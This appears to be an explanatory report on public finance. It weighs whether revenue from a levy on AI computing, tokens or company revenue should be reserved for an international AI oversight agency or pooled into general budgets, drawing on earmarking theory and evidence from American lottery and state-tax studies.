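# Should revenue from an AI levy be reserved for oversight or paid into general budgets?

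## What would it mean to earmark an AI levy for oversight?

An AI levy is a compulsory charge on AI activity, which could be applied to computing power, chips, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), or the revenue of AI companies. Legislators and economists mostly discuss such charges as a way to replace lost taxes on wages or to support people who lose their jobs. A levy could also fund oversight. If states set up an international agency to oversee the most capable AI systems, the industry would be an obvious source of money to pay its inspectors and engineers.

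States could reserve the levy's revenue for the agency, a practice public-finance economists call earmarking or hypothecation. Or they could pool it by paying it into a general budget, where every purpose competes for money. The agency would then be funded by assessed contributions, the membership payments that states owe an international organisation under an agreed scale.

Governments have started to ask for such an agency, but it does not exist yet and who would pay for it is undecided. The most prominent request is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched in September with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It asks members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds of capability. Twenty-two leaders endorsed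 it, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. At a summit in Barbados later that autumn, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a multilateral framework by the following year, backed by independent oversight, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

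### The levy and its base

A levy's base is the quantity used to calculate the tax. A compute levy is an AI levy whose base is computing power, measured by use, capacity or spending. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht draws on the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to distinguish between taxing the stock of computing equipment and taxing the flow of its use. A company owes a stock tax on its chips and data centres even when they are idle, so the tax works like any other tax on capital. A flow tax, charged per hour of processing or per unit of electricity, rises and falls with activity. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax similar to a flow tax, which Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

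The choice of tax base also determines which activities are taxed. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens falls mainly on the use of finished models and misses most of the training of new ones. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing reaches both, but a company can avoid it by building its own data centres unless the tax also covers internal use. For a tax meant to fund regulators, they suggest a base tied to the activity that creates the need for oversight, such as the computing power used in frontier training. This is sensible, and it makes a token tax a poor way to fund an agency that mainly polices training runs. The agency's revenue would depend on the volume of chatbot traffic, which could grow while training slowed, or the reverse.

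### Strong and weak earmarks

"Earmarked" covers very different arrangements, two of which Wilkinson (1994) distinguished in *Paying for public spending*. Under a strong earmark, revenue determines spending on the purpose, or at least the two must match. Voters may even set the tax rate and the amount of spending by referendum. Under a weak earmark, the link is a formality. The government decides spending separately and labels the tax to inform people of what a service costs.

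Britain has both pure and nominal earmarks. Households that watch television pay a licence fee that finances the BBC, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Hyping hypothecation* gives this as perhaps the best case of a pure earmark. Wilkinson's main example of a nominal one is National Insurance. Workers' contributions go into a National Insurance Fund that pays for certain benefits, but the receipts do not determine how much the state spends on them. London's congestion charge falls between the two, because its net revenue is spent on public transport, which also has other sources of money.

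Suppose an AI levy raises $100 million in one year and $60 million in the next. With a strong earmark, the oversight agency receives $100 million and then $60 million, whether or not its workload has fallen. With a weak earmark, the legislature might give the agency $80 million in both years, and labeling the levy as oversight money would not affect that amount.

Suppose the agency already received $70 million from general taxation before the levy arrived. If the government takes that money back once the $100 million comes in, spending on oversight rises by only $30 million. The ease with which dedicated money replaces other money is called fungibility, and it can weaken even an earmark that looks strong on paper.

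Politicians tend to offer weak earmarks that voters take to be strong ones. When British politicians and think tanks floated an "NHS tax" in 2014, they hoped people would accept a tax rise if they knew the money went to the health service. But the proposals were for weak earmarks, as the New Statesman (2014) explained when it presented a report by the think tank CentreForum, and would not necessarily have brought the health service more money. Politicians could likewise promote an "AI safety levy" that would not necessarily increase funding for oversight.

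Wilkinson's distinction needs some adjustment to fit an international agency, because she had in mind a single state where one parliament both raises the tax and approves the spending. A national parliament can promise its AI revenue to an international agency, but it cannot make the agency's budget match that revenue, because other governments also vote on the budget. The agency also cannot compel the parliament to keep its promise. A strong earmark would therefore require a treaty, and it would stay strong only as long as the parties honoured it.

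### Supervisory fees and donors' earmarks

A supervisory fee, which charges regulated companies for the cost of supervising them, is easy to confuse with an earmarked tax. The authority works out what supervision will cost and divides the bill among the companies, whereas under a strong earmark the legislature fixes a rate and the agency gets whatever the rate brings in. In the invented example above, an agency that costs $80 million a year would collect $80 million in fees in both years, and the companies would pay a higher rate in the year when their business shrank.

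Faivre and Cen, who use the American term "user fee", cite the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent for funding AI oversight through a tax. The agency pays for part of its tobacco regulation through fees on tobacco companies. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that the legal design differs, but the difference goes beyond that. The tobacco case shows that an industry can be made to finance its own regulator, but it is not evidence about an agency whose income depends on the amount of taxable activity.

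The second kind is the earmarked voluntary contribution. In the finances of international organisations, "earmarked" usually describes an optional gift for a use that the donor names. No tax is involved, and the donor may give nothing the next year. An organisation could receive such gifts alongside compulsory contributions. The share of its income that it reports as earmarked therefore measures how far donors steer its work. That figure has no bearing on what a dedicated tax would do, and arguments against earmarked gifts do not automatically count against earmarked taxes.

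### Four ways to pay for an agency

Four arrangements cover most of the ground between full pooling and a tax that companies pay straight to the agency.

| Arrangement | Who collects from companies | Who decides the agency's budget | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled national levy with assessed contributions | National tax offices, for the general budget | Member states, in the agency's governing body | Any national government or legislature that pays late or withholds |
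| Shared national levy | National tax offices, which pass on a fixed share | The treaty fixes the share; the governing body decides how to spend it | A state that keeps the share or cuts its levy |
| Direct international levy | The agency | The governing body, within the rate that the treaty allows | Companies that refuse to pay, and states that decline to enforce the bill |
| Compute-based assessment | National tax offices, if the state chooses to have a levy | Member states, in the agency's governing body | Any national government or legislature that pays late or withholds |

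Suppose an agency needs $500 million a year. One member country hosts 60% of the members' computing power and owes 22% of the agency's budget under an ordinary scale of contributions. That country's own AI levy raises $4 billion.

Under the pooled arrangement, the country owes $110 million however much the levy raises, and would owe the same if parliament abolished the levy. The money is at risk in the annual vote, which also decides funding for roads and hospitals.

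Suppose the treaty fixes the agency's share of a shared national levy at 5%, and the country passes on $200 million. If the levy's yield halves the following year, the agency gets $100 million, though nobody has voted to cut its funding. Parliament could deliberately cause the same fall by halving the rate. A treaty that fixed the share but not the rate would therefore protect the agency rather poorly, and the drafters would presumably want a minimum rate as well.

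A direct international levy keeps the money out of the national budget. Companies would file returns with the international agency and pay it directly. The agency could not enforce payment itself, so it would depend on national courts and authorities to get access to company records and recover unpaid bills. The host state could therefore in effect block collection, even though the money never passes through its treasury. Whether the levy is a tax or a fee depends on whether the rate or the budget is set first. It is a tax with a strong earmark if the treaty fixes the rate and the agency spends what comes in, but it is effectively a supervisory fee if the governing body adopts a budget and sets the rate to cover it.

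Finally, under an assessment based on computing power, the country owes 60% of $500 million, or $300 million. It may raise the money through an AI levy, income tax or borrowing, so no revenue is earmarked. But a state that pays more when it reports more computing power has a reason to report less, which might be a problem for an agency that relies on honest counts of chips.

Only the shared levy and the direct levy are strictly earmarks. The compute-based assessment is a useful comparison because it charges the places where AI activity happens without dedicating any tax. If it would be as good as a levy by some criterion, such as fairness between states, then that benefit comes from the compute-based scale, and earmarking adds nothing to it.

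### Where current proposals send the revenue

The bill in the US Congress that comes closest to a compute levy would spend its revenue on jobs. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6. Large AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and the rates would climb if unemployment rises above 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. The agency would make grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Up to a fifth of the bill's trust fund could go to job training each year, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

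Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the sponsors' own account, does not list AI oversight among the uses of the revenue. But the bill's sliding tax rate addresses a weakness of strong earmarks, which is that revenue can stop matching need. It ties the rate to unemployment as a measure of need. An oversight levy could use a similar rate if people could agree on how to measure the amount of oversight AI requires, which is much harder to measure than unemployment.

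Other American proposals have similar purposes. Senator Ron Wyden would use some of the revenue from a data-centre excise tax to support displaced workers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren would invest the proceeds of an AI tax in workers. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from AI firms and "provide resources to reinvest in workers", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Kelly had not specified whether the contributions would be a tax, so they may not count as a levy. OpenAI has suggested funding social programmes through higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or new taxes on automated labour.

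Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take shares instead of cash. AI companies above a revenue threshold would issue new equity until the Treasury held half of each company. The shares would go into a trust fund. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less the costs of running the fund, for direct payments to the public and for goods such as health care, education and housing. The earmark is weaker than the term "trust fund" suggests, because Congress would still have to pass the appropriation.

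The Sanders bill provides a kind of oversight. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place directors on company boards, with public safety among its goals. The fund would cover its running costs before distributing any money. This is the closest these bills come to an overseer funded by a levy, but the commission would act as a shareholder and answer to only one country.

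Faivre and Cen are unusual in making oversight a main reason for taxing AI. They name three purposes for such a tax: correcting harmful activity by putting a price on it, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and funding regulatory capacity. They support the third by pointing out that current American budgets are small and insecure. Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in fiscal year 2026, with up to $10 million for the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The request for 2027 was $73 million. They argue that a tax on the sector would give regulators steady funding that does not depend on shifting political priorities.

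But the argument works only if the revenue is earmarked, as they partly acknowledge. They write that the money may not reach its intended use unless a statute reserves it, but that leaving it unreserved lets governments move it as needs change. They treat this as a design choice and do not settle it. Without an earmark, though, regulators would still have to ask for appropriations each year, from a somewhat larger budget. The argument also concerns American regulators under a single legislature, and it applies to an international agency only if states agree to pass the money on.

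There are also international proposals, but those that would raise money would leave it with national governments. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, sees a UN tax treaty as a way to tax multinational technology companies properly, so that governments can manage the effects of AI on their people. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a progressive tax on corporate profits, coordinated worldwide, to protect countries' tax bases. Guterres has proposed a Global AI Capacity Development Fund to help countries test AI systems in local conditions, according to UA.News in *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The fund still needs a source of money. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), the longest recent catalogue of options, covers taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, all at the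 local, state or federal level in the United States.

The only detailed plan for an international agency that spells out its funding does not use a levy. The draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify limits on AI development. Members would fund its regular budget through assessed contributions on a scale derived from that of the United Nations, with a minimum and maximum set by the agency's 15-member Executive Council. The council would recommend the budget and a conference of all the parties would adopt it, with each party having one vote however much it contributes. Members could also make voluntary contributions earmarked, in the donor's sense of the word, for listed purposes, including research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their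 developers intend) and helping other members build expertise.

The choice is a little surprising, because the same agency would have divisions for tracking chips and verifying their use, and so would hold the records that a compute levy or a compute-based assessment requires. Perhaps the drafters preferred a scale that states already accept. A related draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives control to a council that begins with only the United States and China. Any funding rule would work differently there, since the two states paying the most would also run the agency.

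No published proposal appears to direct revenue from a compute levy to an international agency, though some come close. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international AI agency with rules indexed to computing power and usage reports from data centres, which would provide a base for a levy. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes regulating frontier computing on the model of carbon markets because chips, data centres and electricity can be counted. Such a market can raise public revenue if the permits are auctioned, and the proceeds could in principle go to an international body, but this would be a different instrument from a levy. Evidence on how an earmarked levy works therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from national taxes on goods such as petrol and tobacco and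 from international agencies in older fields.

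## When do economists think a tax should be tied to one purpose?

Most economists think a tax should rarely be tied to one purpose, because earmarking limits a government's freedom to spend each dollar where it does the most good. In *The Earmarking of Government Revenue*, a review of the World Bank's experience, McCleary (1991) sets out the rule behind this view, that a budget is right when the last dollar spent on each use adds the same benefit. If the last dollar spent on schools does less good than the last dollar spent on roads, the government should shift money from schools to roads until the two do equal good, but it can't shift revenue from a tax reserved for schools.

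McCleary also repeats complaints, from a 1965 survey by Elizabeth Deran, that earmarks weaken control of the budget, limit the choices of ministers and legislators, and tend to outlive their usefulness. He adds that an agency with guaranteed funding may escape the scrutiny other agencies face and waste some of its funding on overhead.

### What a mismatch costs

An invented example illustrates the loss. Suppose that spending E million dollars a year on AI oversight produces public benefits worth 40√E million dollars. Each extra million then does less good than the one before, as it would if inspectors started with the most dangerous training runs and worked down. Suppose also that a dollar of public money is worth one dollar in any other use. The net benefit of oversight is then 40√E − E million dollars. An extra dollar of oversight brings 20/√E dollars of benefit, which falls to one dollar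 when E is 400. The best budget is therefore $400 million a year, with benefits of $800 million and a net benefit of $400 million.

If a strong earmark yields $700 million, the net benefit is about $358 million, which is $42 million less than with the best budget. The last dollar spent on oversight brings only 76 cents of benefit. If the levy yields $250 million, the loss is about $18 million, because the agency can't spend more even though another dollar of oversight would bring $1.26 of benefit.

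With these numbers the loss always equals (√E − 20)², so small errors cause little loss, but large ones cause much more. Much of the loss comes from having to spend the money in the year it arrives. If the levy yields 700 one year and 250 the next, an agency with a reserve could spend 475 in both years and lose only about 3 each time. According to Bös (1999) in *Earmarked Taxation*, Swiss law similarly puts any petrol tax surplus not needed for transport into an account for transport spending in later years.

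A reserve does not help when a levy raises too much every year. Bös describes a German state that taxed water users to compensate farmers for losses from environmental restrictions. When the tax raised more than the compensation cost, the state gave up the earmark. An AI levy that grew with the industry could also raise more than its purpose requires.

The example so far favors the general budget because it assumes that legislators would give oversight exactly $400 million. If they gave it only $183 million, the loss would be $42 million, the same as under the earmark that yields $700 million. If they gave it less than that, even the oversized earmark would do better. The standard objection to earmarking therefore depends on how governments actually set budgets, and its best-known critic attacked it on that point.

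### Buchanan's reply

The traditional theory has a single planner who decides on all taxes and spending. An earmark constrains the planner, so it can't improve the outcome and may worsen it. Buchanan (1963), in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, replaced the planner with a political process. In his account of a general budget, an authority first fixes each service's share of the money, and voters then decide only the total. Under majority rule the median voter determines that total, because as many people want a larger budget than she does as want a smaller one. She has to take the shares as given, so she is buying public services in a fixed bundle. If each service had its own tax, she could choose the amount of each.

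Suppose the median voter values oversight at 40√E, as before, and policing at 60√P, where P is the police budget. With separate taxes, she would choose 400 for oversight and 900 for policing, for a net benefit of 1,300. If an authority instead splits a general budget evenly between the two services, the best total she can vote for is 1,250, with 625 for each. That gives her more oversight and less policing than she wants, and her net benefit falls to 1,250.

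Oversight could just as easily get less than the voter wants. If the authority gives it 10% of the budget, her best total is 1,210, of which oversight gets 121, less than a third of what she would have chosen. She can't fix this by voting for a larger budget, since 90 cents of each extra dollar would go to the police.

The two systems give the same result if the authority picks her preferred split. More generally, McCleary notes that they give the same result when all voters want the same things, or when the same voter holds the middle position on both the size of the budget and its use. The case for separate taxes therefore depends on voters disagreeing. Groups that distrust each other may refuse to vote for a tax without knowing where the money will go, or for spending without knowing who will pay, so a package that settles both can pass when neither the tax nor the spending would pass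 alone.

Buchanan took the idea of linking tax and spending decisions from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted each spending proposal to come with its own source of revenue and to need much more than a bare majority to pass. *The broken bridge of public finance*, an article on this history, argues that modern legislatures still earmark taxes in name but no longer link the two decisions, and that earmarks often hide the shifting of other money elsewhere. Buchanan later argued that economists had condemned earmarking only because their model of politics left out democracy.

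Bös argues that even in a democracy, the median voter never chooses as freely as Buchanan assumed, because the agency that organises the vote and decides which options go on the ballot has interests of its own. He adds that Germany has no referendums at the federal level.

An international AI agency would be even further from Buchanan's model, because delegates of states, rather than voters, would choose its budget. Treating each state as a voter partly restores the argument, but each state's share of the cost must then be close to its share of the benefit. With a levy on companies, the two shares could be far apart. If states count their companies' payments as their own costs, a state that receives 20% of the benefits of oversight and whose companies pay 60% of the levy would prefer an agency budget of about $44 million. A state that receives 2% of the benefits and whose companies pay 0.5%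 of the levy would prefer $6.4 billion. The efficient budget is still $400 million. If every state has one vote and most host few AI companies, the median state will vote for far too much oversight. If the main host states have a veto, the agency will get far too little money.

The same problem exists inside a single country. In the chapter *Tax Institutions and Individual Fiscal Choice*, Buchanan classed a tax on corporate income as indirect because corporations don't vote, even though they may influence political decisions. Voters who expect AI companies to pay for oversight have little reason to weigh its cost, at least until the companies raise their prices. A separate levy would let voters choose the amount of oversight, but they would base that choice on the wrong price.

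### Should those who gain pay?

Under the benefit principle, people pay for public services according to what they gain from them. Petrol taxes that fund roads are the usual example. People who use the roads more buy more petrol, so the tax works roughly like a price. Lee and Wagner call this "quasi-pricing" and regard it as a common argument for earmarking where a government can't or won't charge for a service directly. The Centre for Independent Studies (2015), an Australian think tank, sees a limited use for earmarks where users or beneficiaries can pay. For the rest of the budget, it thinks the conditions for earmarking are hard to meet, partly because revenue rises and falls with the economy.

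The principle supports a type of tax but doesn't by itself require reserving the revenue for one purpose. A government could charge drivers for roads and pay the money into its general budget. McCleary therefore asks for a further reason to reserve the money, such as better tax collection or protection for the service.

His most favourable case is a municipal tax in Colombia. A city selects a project, such as a new street, and marks out the area that will benefit. Officials estimate how much land values there will rise and divide the cost among the owners. The tax has paid for a good deal of building in Colombian cities, although they collect much less than owners owe. Unlike with most earmarks, the city chooses the project first and then raises the money for it, so revenue doesn't determine how much it builds. In this respect the tax is closer to a supervisory fee than to a strong earmark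 with a fixed rate.

Most of the other cases in his review went badly. Turkey's earmarked funds grew from 8% of central government revenue in 1983 to more than 20% in 1987, and beneficiaries paid for almost none of them. One fund taxed agricultural exports while another subsidised them at the same rate. Road funds fit the benefit principle much better, but of the five African and Latin American countries that World Bank evaluators examined, only Ghana had some success. Inflation reduced the real value of fuel taxes, so officials had to keep adjusting the rates, and governments short of money froze or diverted the funds. In McCleary's view, a good earmark has to price the service properly and also supply money without repeated political decisions. These aims conflict because a proper price needs frequent adjustment.

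He ends with nine questions for any proposed earmark. An AI levy for an international agency would answer them roughly as follows.

| McCleary's question | An AI levy for an international agency |
|---|---|
| Do the beneficiaries pay? | Mostly not: companies pay, and people everywhere gain |
| Does the service need an earmark as well as a charge? | Only if states would otherwise underfund the agency |
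| Will revenue meet present and future needs? | It may be large enough, but it follows AI activity and not the agency's workload |
| Will the tax distort the economy much? | Probably not at a low rate, though companies may shift to untaxed kinds of computing |
| Do clear rules govern what the money buys? | A treaty could set them |
| Do audits protect against misuse? | A treaty could require them |
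| Does the scheme fit wider government policy, preferably with one body to check? | No finance ministry stands above the member states |
| Can an agency do the work? | States would have to build one |
| Does the earmark have an end date or a review? | A treaty could include one |

Careful drafting can deal with several of these, but not the first. Protection from a dangerous AI system is close to what economists call a pure public good: one person's protection leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude those who haven't paid. McCleary thinks earmarking works poorly for such goods because people have no reason to reveal what the service is worth to them. The companies may gain something, such as customers' trust if inspections reassure them. They may also pass the levy on in their prices, so some of the public does pay. But someone who uses a chatbot all day gets no more protection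 from the agency than someone who has never used one, whereas a driver who pays more does so because she uses the road more.

The Centre for Independent Studies also argues that when federal and state governments share responsibility for a service, an earmarked tax can't make either of them accountable for all of it. National regulators and an international agency would share responsibility for AI oversight in much the same way.

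A better justification for the levy is that those who create the need for oversight should pay for it. Companies that train frontier models create the risks, so it seems fair to charge them. But this argument only supports charging them, and the right kind of charge depends on the aim. If the aim is to make companies pay for the harm they risk, the rate should reflect the expected harm. If such a tax raised $2 billion and good oversight cost $400 million, this reasoning would not require giving the agency all $2 billion. If the aim is to recover the cost of supervision, companies should pay a supervisory fee totaling $400 million. Neither aim supports giving the agency whatever a fixed rate raises.

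### What happens when separate bodies tax and spend

Bös replaces Buchanan's voter with a parliament in charge of two ministers, one who collects the tax and one who provides the service. Each minister knows something parliament doesn't. The finance minister knows how willing people are to pay, and so how much collection will cost, while the spending minister knows how much the service costs. Both can slack without parliament noticing, and both enjoy the influence that comes with a larger operation. Parliament has to design their pay so that telling the truth is in their interest.

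In Bös's model, parliament must also set the tax before it knows what the service will cost. The tax therefore has to cover the worst case, and in better cases it leaves a surplus. Bös counts a tax as earmarked only if its revenue doesn't exceed spending on the purpose, so a tax with a surplus doesn't qualify. A parliament that wants to maximise public welfare will accept the surplus and use it to lower other taxes. It therefore tends to end up without an earmark, and does so more often than a planner who knows all the costs in advance.

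A parliament that wants to maximise votes is more likely to choose an earmark. If the people who would gain from a surplus bring in no votes, parliament has no reason to leave one, though low costs could still produce one. An earmark is certain only if general taxpayers, who pay the ministers' salaries, also count for at least as much politically as the spending minister's supporters. Parliament then weakens the minister's incentives to please the taxpayers, so the minister makes less effort and costs rise until they use up the revenue. Spending matches the tax, as an earmark requires, but only because the service has become more expensive. In the oversight example, an agency that could have done its work for $400 million would be spending $700 million on it.

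This result is theoretical and has not been tested with data. It depends on the order of events and on a parliament that can dismiss a minister it catches lying. An international agency would differ on the second point, because no single parliament would control both the tax offices and the agency. The order of events would be much the same, though. States would have to set the levy before anyone knew what the next year's inspections would involve, and they would have reason to set it high. In ordinary years money would be left over, and the agency would have little reason to keep its costs down unless the treaty capped its reserve or returned the excess.

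Bös is also unconvinced by the popular arguments for earmarking. One, made in the Tax Policy Center's *Could Earmarking Taxes Help Reduce the Federal Deficit?*, is that earmarked taxes reveal trade-offs and make government more transparent. Bös replies that rational taxpayers can also see the connection between general taxes and the services they fund. That expects a lot of taxpayers, so the transparency argument probably still holds. A related argument is that people who pay into a dedicated fund have more reason to watch how an agency spends it, an effect Dhillon studies as "grass-roots accountability". This effect depends on a service's users monitoring it. Under an AI levy, the payers with the most reason to watch would be the companies being inspected, and they may care more about keeping the agency cheap than about making it thorough.

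Economists mostly dislike earmarking, but it is popular. One possible explanation is that politicians use it to win votes. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, also considers whether governments may earmark because they fear protests against general taxes.

### How low would the ordinary budget have to be?

The best argument against an earmark is that states can make AI companies pay without one. If states put the levy revenue into their general budgets and fund the agency through assessed contributions, the companies that create the risk still pay, and an agency that needs $400 million can get it whether the levy raises $250 million or $700 million. An earmark adds nothing as long as states agree on a sensible budget and pay their contributions.

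The best argument for an earmark is that governments may spend too little on oversight without one. Protection from AI disasters crosses borders, so each state receives only part of the benefit of what it spends and can hope that others will pay. In the example, a state that received 20% of the benefits and had to fund oversight alone would choose a budget of $16 million. The world would be $256 million worse off than with a budget of $400 million, a loss about six times that from the earmark that yields $700 million. Assessed contributions reduce this problem because every member has to pay when one does. But members still have to agree on the total, and those with the largest bills will argue for a small one. A treaty that reserved a levy for oversight could commit members to a source of funding once, so they wouldn't have to renegotiate it with each budget.

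The economic case for an earmark therefore depends on how far the ordinary budget would fall short. In the example, a levy that yields 700 is worth earmarking only if states would otherwise pay less than 183, under half of what oversight needs. Earmarking is easier to justify when the levy is better sized. If the levy yields 350, earmarking it is better than relying on a general budget that would give oversight less than 350, but worse than relying on one that would give between 350 and about 453.

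## Does earmarked money add to what is spent?

Earmarking a levy can cure underfunding only if governments leave an agency's other money alone when the levy revenue arrives. Often they don't.

Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on some purpose and then earmarks $40 million of new tax revenue for it. Because money is fungible, total spending on that purpose can be anywhere from $100 million, if the government moves $40 million of the old money elsewhere, to $140 million, if the old money stays in place. An auditor who checks only the new tax's account will find nothing wrong in either case. Before Massachusetts voters decided on an income tax for education and transport, the Beacon Hill Institute's *Earmarking Massachusetts State Income Tax Revenues* (2022) warned them that nobody could guarantee the promised $1.9 billion would raise spending by that much.

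The pass-through rate is the share of each earmarked dollar that becomes extra spending on the purpose. In the example, a rise from $100 million to $110 million means a rate of 25%. The right baseline is what the government would have spent without the earmark, which may differ from what it spent the year before. If the budget would have grown to $120 million anyway, a total of $130 million still means a rate of 25%, though a minister could truthfully announce an increase of $30 million.

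The minimum pass-through rate depends on how much general money the government could withdraw. If the purpose would otherwise have received G in general money, and the agency spends all of the earmarked revenue E, total spending can't fall below E, so the pass-through rate is at least (E − G)/E. If E is 40 and G is 10, the rate is at least 75%. When G is larger than E, the rate can be zero, or negative if the government withdraws more than the earmark brings in.

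### What a new agency could lose

A levy for a new international AI agency can displace other funding, even though the agency would start with no budget to cut, because states would presumably have paid for it in some other way. Suppose members would have paid $100 million a year in assessed contributions, and a levy brings in $150 million. If members then contribute only $20 million, the agency has $170 million. That is $70 million more than it would have had without the levy, a pass-through rate of 47%. If members also take $30 million from their national AI institutes, on the grounds that the agency now does that work, total oversight spending rises by only $40 million, and the rate falls to 27%.

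Cuts to national institutes could offset only a little of the levy money for now, because the institutes are small. If the United States passed $200 million of levy revenue to an international agency and withdrew the $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, spending would still rise by $145 million. The bigger danger is that governments skip increases they would otherwise have made. An institute whose budget would have grown to $150 million might stay at $55 million because the agency exists, and no budget would show a cut. Some of this would be sensible, since ten national institutes don't all need to test the same model.

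### Lottery money for American schools

The most useful evidence on whether earmarked money adds to spending comes from American state lotteries, because some states earmark the profits for schools and others pay them into the general fund. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) covers lottery states over several years. Of 38 states with lotteries, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary education. In those states, 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts. In states that used the general fund, a dollar of profit raised state money for schools by about 30 cents.

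A government with more money spends some of it on schools whatever the law requires, so the earmark itself adds only 20 to 40 cents per dollar. That is the relevant number for choosing between an earmarked AI levy and a pooled one. Districts then spent at least 80% of the lottery money they received on schools, so as little as 40 to 56 cents of each earmarked dollar may have become school spending.

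These estimates changed considerably before publication. Zhang's 2004 dissertation, *Economic Analysis of State Lotteries in the United States*, put the figure at 60 to 80 cents for earmarked profits and about 50 cents for the general fund, a gap of only 10 to 30 cents. The dissertation and the article may not measure quite the same spending, but the estimates changed enough to make the exact gap doubtful. *Does Earmarking Matter?* (Novarro, 2002) found that an earmarked dollar raised school spending by 36 cents more than an unearmarked one, near the top of the published range.

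Money often stays in the budget that first receives it, which economists call the flypaper effect. In theory, earmarking lottery profits for schools should raise school spending no more than the same money would without the earmark, because school budgets are far larger than lottery profits and legislatures have plenty of general money to withdraw. Most of the evidence for the flypaper effect concerns grants from one level of government to another. *Dedicating Tax Revenue* (Crowley and Hoffer, 2012) reports that estimates generally run from 30 to 70 cents on the dollar, with a median of about 45.

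Politics could raise or lower the rate. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, suggest that an earmark may increase the political reward for spending on schools, so that legislators add money of their own. Or a well-advertised education lottery may persuade voters that schools already have enough, letting legislators move money out. The second seems the greater risk for AI oversight, because hardly anyone would notice an inspection agency losing engineers the way parents notice a school losing teachers.

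Earmarking can also change how money is divided within the purpose it is reserved for. Bell, Wehde and Stucky (2020), in *Supplement or Supplant?*, studied lottery earmarks for higher education between 1990 and 2009. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in states that adopted the policy with the change over the same period in states that did not. They found a slight rise in overall appropriations and a large rise in merit scholarships, but a fall in aid for students in financial need. A levy reserved for oversight could likewise pay for more research grants while inspections were cut.

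Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue*, an account of the same research, attributes some of the risk of substitution to weak rules. Federal Title I grants to schools come with safeguards against it, whereas lottery money for higher education has few or none. A treaty could require members to keep up their national spending on AI oversight, but officials would still have to guess how much that spending would have grown without the levy.

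### Taxes that American states reserve

Studies of ordinary earmarked taxes are less encouraging. Dye and McGuire (1992), in *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures*, examined total state spending and spending on schools, highways and aid to other local governments. An extra earmarked dollar raised spending either not at all or by much less than a dollar. Where earmarked revenue made up a larger share of a category's budget, spending was the same or lower. This may be partly arithmetic, because the same petrol tax makes up a larger share of the roads budget in a state that spends less on roads.

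Crowley and Hoffer looked at each earmarked tax separately. Their data cover 49 states, all but Alaska, in 1988, 1993 and 2005. New Jersey's figures for 2005 are missing, which leaves 146 observations. Their basic equation, with all sums per person and adjusted for inflation, is:

spending on the purpose = β × earmarked revenue + γ × other revenue + controls

Here β is the extra spending associated with one more earmarked dollar, so it equals the pass-through rate if the relationship is causal. The controls include income, federal grants, the age of the population, the governor's party, the year and the region. Crowley and Hoffer also ran the equation for all other spending and for total spending, to see where the money went if it didn't reach its purpose. The table gives some of their results in dollars per earmarked dollar. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from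 zero.

| Tax and purpose | Spending on the purpose | Other spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax for education | 0.23* | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Personal income tax for education | 0.56 | 0.11* | 0.68 |
| Corporate income tax for education | −1.83 | 4.36 | 2.53 |
| Alcohol tax for education | 15.27 | −11.63 | 3.64* |
| Sales tax for local governments | 0.83 | 0.37* | 1.20 |
| Petrol tax for highways | 0.26* | −0.24* | 0.02* |

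Of the 15 earmarks in the study, eight had no clear effect on spending for their intended purpose, five raised it and two lowered it. Crowley and Hoffer conclude that governments use popular causes to win tax increases that voters would otherwise refuse, and then spend the money on other things. The sales tax for education fits this explanation well.

Other rows don't look like pass-through rates. A dollar of alcohol tax can't plausibly cause $15.27 of school spending. When Crowley and Hoffer kept only the states with that earmark, the estimate rose to $50.79, based on 15 observations. More likely, states that reserve a lot of alcohol tax for schools also spend more on schools for other reasons. The equation allows for differences between regions but not for lasting differences between states in the same region, so it can't separate the earmark's effect from those other reasons.

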